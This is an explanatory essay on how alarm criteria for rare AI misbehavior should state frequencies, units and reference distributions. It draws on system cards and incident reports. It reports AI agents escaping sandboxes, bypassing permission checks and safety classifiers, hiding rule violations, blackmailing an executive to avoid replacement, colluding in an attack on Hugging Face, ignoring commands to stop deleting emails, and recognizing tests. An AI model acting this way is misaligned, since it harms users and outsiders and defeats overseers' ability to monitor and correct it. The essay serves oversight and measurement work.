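# How often is often enough? Frequency thresholds for rare AI misbehavior in alarm criteria

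## Why an alarm criterion has to state a frequency

An alarm criterion is a condition that people write down in advance and agree to treat as grounds for concern or action if an AI system meets it. The action might be halting a release, reporting to a regulator, or tightening limits on what the system may do unsupervised. A simple criterion could read: "If the model tries to disable the software that monitors it, the company withdraws the model."

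An alarm criterion is best written early, because judgment gets worse after an incident. By then the developer has a product on sale and the critic wants a prediction proved right. The incident is usually ambiguous, too. The model did something it shouldn't have, little or no harm followed, and reasonable people can call it a bug or a warning. The wording is easier to agree on before an incident, when nobody knows whom it will favor. A fixed criterion also keeps people who are inclined to worry from raising an alarm at every oddity, which would make the public stop listening.

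An alarm criterion works only if people can tell whether the system has met it. People can easily describe a behavior carefully but leave out the frequency threshold, which states how often the behavior must occur. For AI systems built on language models, this omission makes the criterion unusable because of how those models produce text.

### A behavior has a probability

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks the others more often. At ordinary settings,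 giving the model the same input twice will usually produce different outputs.

Runs of the same model on the same input often differ only in wording, but sometimes a single sampled token changes the course of the whole run. Suppose a coding assistant finds that it lacks permission to edit a file, and the model then puts 99.9% of its probability on tokens that begin a question to the user and 0.1% on tokens that begin a workaround. In about 999 of 1,000 runs the assistant will ask the user, and in the remaining one it will edit the file without permission.

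For a fixed input $x$, the probability of a complete output $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text so far. The chance of the behavior is the sum over all the outputs that show it:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)$$

Here $B$ is the set of outputs that show the behavior, and $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of input $x$. There are too many possible outputs to compute this sum directly, so testers estimate it by running the input many times and counting how often the behavior appears. Averaging $p(x)$ over the inputs of interest gives the rate of the behavior.

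Testers already measure how often a model succeeds when they test its skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a test report published with the model, describes 35 hacking challenges that the model attempted ten times each. It also mentions that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.6 can therefore attack Firefox, but it almost never succeeds.

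Whether a model deceives its users or evades its monitors depends on how often it must do so to count. Read literally, "if the model does X" means "if it ever does X". On that reading, nearly any model that enough people use will meet nearly any criterion, because sampling gives a great many outputs some small probability. (Some setups discard the least likely tokens at each step, which removes the most improbable outputs, but a behavior that can be worded in millions of ways seldom disappears altogether.) If "does X" means "does X as a rule", hardly any model will meet the criterion. Whoever wrote the criterion probably meant something in between.

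### Rate times volume

The number of occurrences to expect is the rate multiplied by the volume of use. Taking one use to be one request and its answer, three rates and two volumes give:

| Rate | At 1 million uses a day | At 1 billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day | 1,000,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 1,000 days | 1 a day |

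These are averages. Where the table shows one occurrence a day, about 37% of days will have none if the uses are independent ($e^{-1} \approx 0.37$).

Testing is unlikely to distinguish the lower two rows. Someone who runs each model 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million behavior and next to no chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion behavior, so both models would almost certainly look clean. But at a billion uses a day, one misbehaves a thousand times as often as the other. The deployment-scale total, which is rate times volume, also grows with usage even if the model doesn't change.

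### Two true descriptions of one model

A criterion might read "alarm if the model breaks out of its sandbox", the closed-off computing environment it should not be able to leave. If the model handles a million tasks a day and breaks out in one of every 5,000, the developer can truthfully say that this happens only once in thousands of tries, and a critic can truthfully say that it happens 200 times a day. The criterion doesn't state how frequent breakouts must be to trigger an alarm, so whoever has more influence at the time decides whether to raise one.

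Something close to the first half of this has already happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one underlying model, describes a test in which an outside partner put the model in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler on the outside. In "one of thousands of trials" the model submitted code that, when compiled, fetched files from outside the sandbox. The partner called the case borderline. Anthropic rated its severity low because the model had hidden nothing, altered nothing outside the evaluation and used no hacking techniques such as forged credentials. When the partner searched its earlier records, it found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

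Low severity seems a fair verdict. But one breach in "thousands" of trials, whether that means 2,000 or 9,000, is roughly 110 to 500 breaches per million such trials. That figure needs heavy caveats, because few real tasks offer an opening like that compiler, the partner has since closed that opening, and a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Still, someone who had agreed to the sandbox criterion, which states no frequency, could cite the incident as a clear breach, and someone else could dismiss it as a fluke, without either getting a fact wrong.

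If a criterion is met whenever a behavior is seen in testing, the result depends on the size of the test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about 2,300 sessions in which another AI model probed for bad behavior, and separately had software review several hundred thousand transcripts from training. If a behavior occurs in one run in 10,000, a test of 2,300 runs has about a one in five chance of containing it at all, while a test of 200,000 runs should contain it about 20 times. The criterion would be met in the larger test and probably not in the smaller one, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

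Before letting staff use an early Mythos Preview in its internal coding tools, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review. Reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but the most worrying behaviors surfaced later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic attributed the miss to the short review period, the small group of testers and the difficulty of simulating very long tasks. It added that many of the worst behaviors are rare enough that finding them takes a large number of transcripts.

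### "Rare" and "very rare" in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's 2026 cards are a good place to see what happens when developers describe frequency in words, partly because the cards mostly give figures alongside "rare" and "very rare". Below, a completion is a single output of the model.

| Model | Word | Behavior | Figure | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | rare | Getting around restrictions to reach the user's goal | under 0.01% of completions | under 100 |
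| Mythos Preview | very rare | Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and then reporting it as a find | under 0.0002% of completions | under 2 |
| Mythos Preview | very rare | Trying to manipulate an AI judge with planted instructions | fewer than 10 instances | unknown |
| Mythos Preview | rare | Trying to get past network restrictions during training | about 0.05% of training episodes | about 500 |
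| Fable 5.1 (September) | rare | Working around safety classifiers | under 0.01% of completions | under 100 |
| Fable 5.1 | very rare | Writing scripts to launch other agents with permission checks off | under 0.001% of completions | under 10 |

Most of these figures are upper limits, so "under 0.01%" fits both a behavior that occurs 90 times in a million completions and one that occurs five times. The figures attached to the same word also vary. The limit given for "very rare" was five times higher in September than in April. Because the figures describe particular behaviors and don't define the terms, it is hard to know whether the company loosened its usage or merely had less data behind the later claim. Within the April card alone, "rare" covers both a limit of 100 per million and, for the network restrictions, a measured rate of about 500 per million, though the second figure counts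 whole training episodes, each of which may contain many completions.

Anthropic gives two figures, a few paragraphs apart, for how often an early Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it: under 0.001% of interactions, and under one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. The second limit is a tenth of the first, though an interaction may not be the same unit as a transcript. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in settings that make a cover-up more tempting.

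The most serious figure is Anthropic's count of "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all from earlier versions of the model. This count can't be converted to a rate without knowing how much staff used the model. Thirty-six incidents in 100,000 completions would be 360 per million, well above the ceiling for "rare", but the same number in 100 million completions would be 0.36 per million, below the ceiling for "very rare".

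Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on November 9. For that release, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The rate for Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model that the September card describes, is about 2,000 times the 0.01% ceiling for getting around restrictions in everyday internal traffic. The two figures don't conflict, because the ceiling is a share of completions in ordinary work and the 21% is a share of scenarios designed to provoke the behavior. But if a criterion read "alarm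 if the model frequently goes outside its sandbox", each side could choose the figure that supported its position.

The cards can reasonably report behavior as "rare" because Anthropic does not use the word as a trigger for anything, but an alarm criterion written that way would be a problem. Thresholds without numbers do exist. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, the blogger thezvi complained about CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. CB-2 concerns what a model can do, not how often it does it, but it also lacks a number. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the work people submitted with the model's help would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi agreed but wanted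 to know what higher number would have changed that judgment.

If a criterion says only "rare," the people under pressure get to decide what counts as rare after they have seen the data. A stated figure can still be gamed. A developer that knows the limit is one in 100,000 can train its model until the monitors report one in 110,000 and stop there. Any figure chosen today will also be somewhat arbitrary, because little evidence links the rate of small misbehaviors to the chance of a large harm. But if a written figure turns out to be badly chosen, anyone can point to it and argue for a better one.

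### What a criterion has to settle

As the Mythos 5.1 figures show, "0.01%" means little until the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Whoever writes the criterion has to specify six things.

- The unit of count, that is, what one trial is: an output, an action, a complete run on a task, a user, a day of deployment.
- The inputs on which testers measure the rate. The term for this stated population is the reference distribution.
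- The number itself, as a rate, a total over all use, or both.
- The confidence people need that the true rate lies on one side of the number before they act.
- The grader, meaning the person or model that labels each output as showing the behavior or not, and how far to trust those labels.
- The evidence allowed: only occurrences that someone has directly counted, or also forecasts from smaller tests. Anthropic concedes in the September card that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of test sessions to characterize well, and for those a criterion that accepts only direct counts from pre-release testing would probably stay silent until the model was in use.

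## What is counted: outputs, actions, episodes or incidents

An AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or an email account, deleted or archived hundreds of emails from a user's inbox while the user told it several times to stop. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) records this as one incident in a collection built from posts on X. Counting ignored commands would give several, and counting deleted or archived emails would give hundreds. Under a threshold of "more than 100 a month", this one event could fall far below the limit or well above it, depending on the unit counted.

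### Seven possible units

For a chatbot that answers questions, the obvious unit is the output, or single reply. The software logs every output, so the denominator is already recorded. Most of Anthropic's figures for "rare" behavior are shares of outputs. Counting outputs works badly when a misbehavior spans many replies. In another case from the X collection, the chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that didn't exist. A grader who saw only one of these replies would probably have passed it or marked it as an ordinary error.

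An action is one thing an agent does with a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Actions are worth counting because most of the harm an agent can do happens through them. But the rate depends heavily on how the agent divides up its work. An agent that reads 400 files one by one and then wipes a database has misbehaved in one action out of 401. If it had read all the files with a single command, the rate would have been one in two.

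An episode is one complete run on a task. Customers want to know whether the agent behaved while doing the job, and counting by episode measures that. But an episode with one bad action counts the same as an episode with fifty, and longer episodes give the agent more opportunities to misbehave.

Measuring the share of users who have encountered the behavior at least once suits harms that build up in one person, such as a chatbot feeding someone's delusions. It also keeps one hobbyist who provokes the model a thousand times from dominating the figures. But it doesn't show how often each user encountered the behavior, and it mixes people who use the system once a month with people who use it all day. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks, someone who runs ten tasks a week for a year has about a 5% chance of encountering the behavior.

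The share of days with at least one occurrence is useful to whoever staffs the response team, but it saturates. At an average of five independent occurrences a day, 99.3% of days have at least one. A hundredfold increase, to 500 a day, raises that share by less than one percentage point.

An agent, as a unit of counting, is one running copy of a model. If a copy does one task and stops, one agent is one episode. The two units differ when a copy carries its memory through many tasks or when many copies work on something together.

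An incident is a set of occurrences that somebody groups together because they share a cause, a place or a victim. The press and regulators usually count incidents. The weaknesses of this unit are that the grouping takes judgment and that there is no total number of possible incidents to divide by to calculate a rate.

### From a rate per action to a rate per episode

Suppose that each action in an episode has the same probability $p$ of being a misbehavior, and that the actions are independent of one another. The chance that one action is clean is $1-p$. The chance that all $k$ actions in the episode are clean is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is not clean is

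$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If an agent has a probability $p = 1/10{,}000$ of misbehaving on each action, independently of the others, then an episode of $k = 500$ actions has a $0.9999^{500} \approx 0.951$ chance of containing no misbehavior. The share of episodes with misbehavior, $P$, is therefore about 4.9%, or about one in twenty. When $kp$ is small, $P$ is close to $kp$, which here is 5%.

At the same rate of misbehavior per action, 0.5% of 50-action episodes and 39% of 5,000-action episodes go wrong. If a criterion sets the limit at 1% of episodes, a model with this rate passes when users give it 50-action jobs and fails when they give it 500-action jobs, even though the model is the same. That may be the right result, since users do encounter more misbehavior, but whoever writes the criterion should decide this in advance by stating the episode length that the limit assumes.

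By the same reasoning, the two uses of "rare" in Anthropic's April card, for under 0.01% of completions and about 0.05% of training episodes, may be consistent. If a training episode held ten completions on average and each affected episode had one bad completion, 0.05% of episodes would be 0.005% of completions, which is half the 0.01% ceiling.

### When the risk sits in a few episodes

The formula assumes that actions are independent, but an agent's actions mostly aren't. Whether an agent looks for a workaround depends on whether something blocks it, and in most episodes nothing does. Once it starts a workaround, its earlier steps become part of the model's input, which makes further steps of the same kind more likely.

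Consider a second model that never misbehaves in 99% of its episodes. In the remaining 1% it misbehaves at a rate of 1 in 100 per action. Its average rate per action is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, the same as before. In a risky episode of 500 actions it is almost certain to misbehave at least once ($1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$), but the other episodes are all clean. Over a million episodes, the two models compare like this:

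| | Risk spread evenly | Risk in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Rate per action | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Episodes affected | about 48,800 (4.9%) | about 9,900 (1.0%) |
| Unwanted actions per affected episode | 1.03 | 5.03 |

The last row holds the general rule. The expected number of unwanted actions in an episode is $kp$ whether or not the actions are independent. If $m$ is the average number of unwanted actions in those episodes that have any, then

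$$P = \frac{kp}{m}$$

Since $m$ can be anywhere from 1 to $k$, the rate per action only narrows the rate per episode to between $p$ and $kp$. In the example, that is between 0.01% and 5%, a 500-fold range. Readers who have only a published rate per action can't narrow this range, but anyone with the logs can count both rates directly and shouldn't use the formula.

Neither model in the table is clearly worse. The model on the left fails five times as many customers. With the model on the right, a monitor has about five chances to catch each bad episode, and the developer may be able to find out what those episodes have in common. A threshold on actions treats the two models the same, but only the model on the left triggers a threshold of 2% of episodes.

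### The AISI test of July 2026

According to the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, its staff ran a single hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. Some agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

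| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 15.6 per 100 runs |
| Runs with at least one, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs with at least one, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| Runs with at least one, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs with at least one, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one such run | 2 of 7 | 29% |
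| Security incidents declared | 1 | no denominator |

A criterion with a limit of 10% of runs would not trigger on the pooled figure of 8.2% but would trigger on the figure for Mythos 5 alone. The criterion should use the Mythos 5 figure, because the pooled figure depends on how AISI happened to divide its runs among models. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same ten runs would have been 12.8% of the total.

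The actions were also clustered. If the 17 Mythos 5 actions had been spread randomly across its 43 runs, about 14 runs would have had at least one, but only nine did. AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most arose from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. That agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so even the affected runs weren't independent.

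A rate per action is harder to get, because the 19 are catalogue entries, and one entry, such as an attempt to win over a project's maintainer, can cover many actions. If every run had taken 500 actions (an invented figure), there would have been 61,000 actions in all. Dividing 19 by 61,000 gives 0.03%, which is too low because it divides grouped entries by individual actions. The numerator and the denominator have to be in the same unit, which is easy to get wrong when one team writes up the events and another supplies the usage data.

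All of these figures come from one challenge with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

### One attack or 700 attackers

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, investigated. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had been using an improvised message board and that about 700 of those went on to take part in the attack.

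The title of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to an AI system's attack on an outside company as one incident. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also treated it as a single event, calling it "a major warning shot". Counting it once is reasonable because the attack had one victim and took a few days. One agent found working credentials and later a way into the servers, and the others mostly learned about it from the board.

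The case for counting 700 is about as good. The agents ran separately, each with its own task and reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the tests and because they were inclined to help their peers. Each agent could have stayed out, as a few did.

The choice of denominator matters as much. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before it began, the share was over 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the same set of experiments, and most of them never found the board. The share of all agents that joined would be 3.5% if the total was 20,000 and 1.4% if it was 50,000. The 90% figure is the best guide to what this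 kind of agent does once it sees others attacking. The 1.4% or 3.5% figure depends more on how often an agent ended up in that position.

Even the count of one incident depends on how its boundaries are drawn. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. It has also described two events outside the investigation's scope: agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued past July 13. Counting these as separate incidents could bring the total to three.

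A criterion about how a model tends to act needs the fraction of agents that joined an attack when they had the chance. If the criterion is instead about how often the outside world is attacked, it needs the number of attacks that began separately. A workable way to get that number is to count only the agents that started an attack without learning it from another agent. A criterion can set limits on both measures.

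### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model. Sharing a model doesn't by itself make the agents' behavior correlated. If testers give the same input $x$ to 100 copies, each copy misbehaves independently with the same elicitation probability $p(x)$, like 100 tosses of one biased coin.

The copies' behavior is correlated when they share circumstances that vary from one occasion to the next. ExploitGym, which describes the hacking tasks OpenAI was using, estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with these impossible tasks, and several agents often had the same task. Communication is a second source of correlation, since a copy that reads another copy's messages has a different input from a copy working alone.

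Suppose that a developer runs 100 batches of 100 agents and that 1% of the agents misbehave. If the agents are independent, a tester who inspects one batch has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad agent ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). If instead all agents in a batch behave alike, so that every agent misbehaves in one batch and none do in the other 99, the chance is 1%. The rate per agent is 1% in both cases, but when agents behave alike, inspecting 100 of them gives the tester little more information than inspecting one.

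Multiplying a rate by the volume of use also becomes unreliable. The product is still the right average if the agents were tested under deployment conditions, but a rate from testing agents one at a time will leave out whatever they do only in groups. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

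### Counts with no denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where its staff found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, including 13 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and one for its predecessor Opus 4.6. The counts for the two models aren't rates, because METR took the incidents that public documents described in enough detail, so the counts depend on how much Anthropic chose to write about each model. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't disclose.

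The X collection has the same gap on a larger scale. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers don't share) in ordinary use. They gathered 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting trouble or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. A stronger model scored each report from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

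The count of 698 depends on the scoring cutoff and the rule for merging reports. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182 and a cutoff of 7 would have left 30. The researchers concede that the merging rule may have combined some distinct events and left some duplicates separate. The OECD recorded the whole study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), in its public monitor of AI incidents.

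The number that people are most likely to repeat is the growth. The first month had 65 incidents and the last had 319, a 4.9-fold rise. The daily average went from 2 to 10, and the statistical tests leave almost no chance that this was luck. They don't identify the cause. The number of incidents in a collection like this is roughly

$$N = V \times p \times r$$

where $V$ is the volume of use, $p$ is the rate of the behavior, and $r$ is the share of occurrences that somebody posts and the researchers' software picks up. A 4.9-fold rise in $N$ means only that the growth in the three factors multiplies to 4.9.

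Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with two others to narrow this down. Over the same months, possible reports of scheming grew 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9 that growth in general discussion doesn't explain. This correction is sensible, but it corrects for $r$ and hardly at all for $V$. The rate need not have changed if people used agents 2.9 times as much in March as in October, and it would have halved if they used them 5.8 times as much. Growth on that scale is plausible, because several widely used agent products came out in those months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw.

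Longer tasks could have the same effect. If the rate of misbehavior stays at 1 in 10,000 actions, going from 100 to 300 actions per episode raises the share of affected episodes from 1.0% to 3.0%, which would account for about all of the unexplained factor. The researchers list more capable models, wider use of agents, changed reporting habits and changed tendencies in the models as possible causes, and say they lack the denominator needed to choose between them. A fall in the count would be just as hard to interpret, since people may lose interest in posting screenshots.

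The collection is much better at showing that a behavior happens outside a laboratory. One authentic transcript is enough for that, and could meet a criterion such as "alarm if this ever occurs in ordinary use". A sudden jump in the number collected is also a good reason to investigate. The researchers compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can point to a problem, but estimating how common it is requires other data.

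The count also gives a lower bound on the rate if the total number of episodes is known. Suppose people ran a billion agent episodes in those five months. Then 698 incidents would mean a rate of at least 0.7 per million episodes, provided the posts were genuine and scored correctly. If only one in 1,000 affected users posted about it, the true rate would be about 700 per million. The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but that nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

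## Which inputs the rate is measured on

*Agentic Misalignment* describes a test Anthropic ran in which its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive would have the model replaced later that day, and that he was having an affair. In 96 of 100 runs the model tried to blackmail him. The paper adds that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use of its own models or anyone else's.

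Both findings can be right, because the inputs differ. A rate belongs to a model together with a reference distribution $D$. It is the average of the elicitation probability $p(x)$ over inputs $x$ drawn from $D$:

$$r(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

For an agent, an input is everything the model receives: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the available tools, the files and the messages so far. The same model's misbehavior rate changes with the input distribution $D$, sometimes by a factor of hundreds.

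### Traffic, written scenarios and optimized inputs

Ordinary traffic is the obvious reference distribution, but a criterion that refers to "production traffic" should say which products, users and weeks it covers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to check forecasts of misbehavior. The analysis left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Its rates therefore describe only part of consumer chat and exclude much of the use in which a model can do the most damage. Traffic also changes over time. The rate of a misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although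 OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

The rate also depends on how conversations are selected from real traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test is much more selective, because it consists of real prompts that had already made a model misbehave. On harassment, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of these prompts, about 330 times the rate of 63.4 per 100,000 turns in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the unsafe share for non-violent wrongdoing rose from 11.4% to 16.3% on the hard prompts but fell from 31.0 to 23.6 per 100,000 turns in traffic.

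Testers can also write scenarios that tempt the model. In the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers closed off the harmless ways out. The emails in the scenario implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody on the board could be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. In a control version, with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. These figures are for 2025 models, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the same tests. All 100 runs for each model used one prompt, so the 96% rate estimates $p(x)$ for a single input and doesn't measure how often users send inputs like it.

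The third source is optimization, in which a tester or an attacker searches for the input with the highest $p(x)$, often with software that rewrites a prompt thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search can turn up an input so odd that no user would ever send it, and can miss real failures by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. So a criterion that covers optimized inputs has to state how hard the testers will search.

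### Three quantities a criterion can limit

An average doesn't show how the risk is spread over the inputs. Jones and colleagues define three quantities for a set of $n$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from the reference distribution, and a criterion can limit any of them.

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries, $\max_i p(x_i)$.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. It counts only the queries that produce the behavior with some regularity.
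- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the $n$ queries produces the behavior when each is sent once, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$.

Suppose testers have a list of 10,000 queries. Model A has an elicitation probability of 50% on one of them and zero on the others. Model B has a probability of 1 in 20,000 on every query.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 0.005% | 0.005% |
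| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.005% |
| Behavior frequency, cut-off 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 39% |

The two models have the same mean rate because half an occurrence in 10,000 queries is 1 in 20,000. Model A's aggregate risk is 50%, since only one query can produce the behavior. For model B, the chance that none of the 10,000 queries produces the behavior is $(1 - 1/20{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the chance of at least one occurrence is about 39%. Model B's risk is lower because it sometimes misbehaves more than once in a pass through the list, which model A can't do.

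A 10% limit on worst-query risk would trigger an alarm for model A and never for model B. Behavior frequency depends on the cut-off. Lowering it from 10% to 0.001% makes all of model B's queries count, but still only one of model A's. The right limit depends on who might be harmed and how. Anyone who discovers model A's bad query has a 99.9% chance of getting the behavior in ten tries, compared with 0.05% for ten tries at any query on model B. But a developer who finds model A's bad query can block it, while model B has no particular query to block.

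Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions on making dangerous substances and found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability. At 100,000 queries, model B's aggregate risk is over 99%.

The gap between 50% and 39% exists only because the list is fixed. If the queries are drawn independently at random from traffic in which model A's bad query makes up 1 in 10,000, that query may be missing or appear more than once, and model A's chance of at least one occurrence is also 39%. For $n$ queries drawn this way, the chance is always $1 - (1 - r)^n$, where $r$ is the mean rate. A limit on aggregate risk over live traffic is therefore a limit on the mean rate at a stated volume, while the other two quantities also depend on how concentrated the risk is.

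Measuring the elicitation probability of individual queries takes more outputs, because a tester has to sample each query many times. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 10,000 queries at least 100 times each. The same test on model B, with 100 samples per query, would produce about 50 occurrences in a million outputs, nearly all on different queries. Each of those queries would seem to have an elicitation probability of 1%, which is 200 times the true figure. Sampling the suspicious queries again, and using only the new samples, removes the error.

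Jones and colleagues also use these quantities to forecast rare behavior in larger deployments. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. Even when the wording of the queries matches, the model may be able to detect that it is in a test, and that difference is hard to remove.

### When the model recognizes the test

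Williams and colleagues used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test. The monitor flagged such remarks in 26.8% of about 10,000 samples from scheming evaluations and 0.018% of about 299,000 samples from production traffic, a nearly 1,500-fold difference.

Like the pooled rate from AISI's hacking challenge, the 26.8% depends on what was pooled. Williams and colleagues combined 15 datasets. One of them, "Sabotage safety eval", supplied about 6,000 of the samples and had a rate of 43.68%, while eight others had a rate of zero. Without "Sabotage safety eval", the pooled rate is about 1.8%, still roughly 100 times the production figure.

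A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. When a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked to classify complete transcripts, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the samples in every group of traditional evaluations and 5.38% of real conversations. It recognized 100% of the tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), though the model had remarked on being tested in only 1.2% of them. Because the copy was classifying finished transcripts on request, the higher figures don't show how often the model suspects a test while working.

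Recognizing tests is not always this easy. OpenAI's detector relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a more varied set of transcripts and measured the chance that a model scores a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Scores also changed depending on which model had written the real transcripts, so a measurement of test recognition also depends on its reference distribution.

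Whether recognition pushes a measured rate up or down depends on how the model behaves once it recognizes a test. Suppose it does so in a share $a$ of test runs, misbehaves at rate $t$ in those runs, and misbehaves at rate $d$ in the rest, as it would in real use. The measured rate is then

$$m = a\,t + (1 - a)\,d$$

Suppose $a = 90\%$ and $d = 1\%$. If the model behaves better when it thinks it is being observed, with $t = 0.1\%$, the measured rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the real rate. If it misbehaves more when it thinks it is in a simulation, because nobody can get hurt, and $t = 5\%$, the measured rate is 4.6%, nearly five times the real rate.

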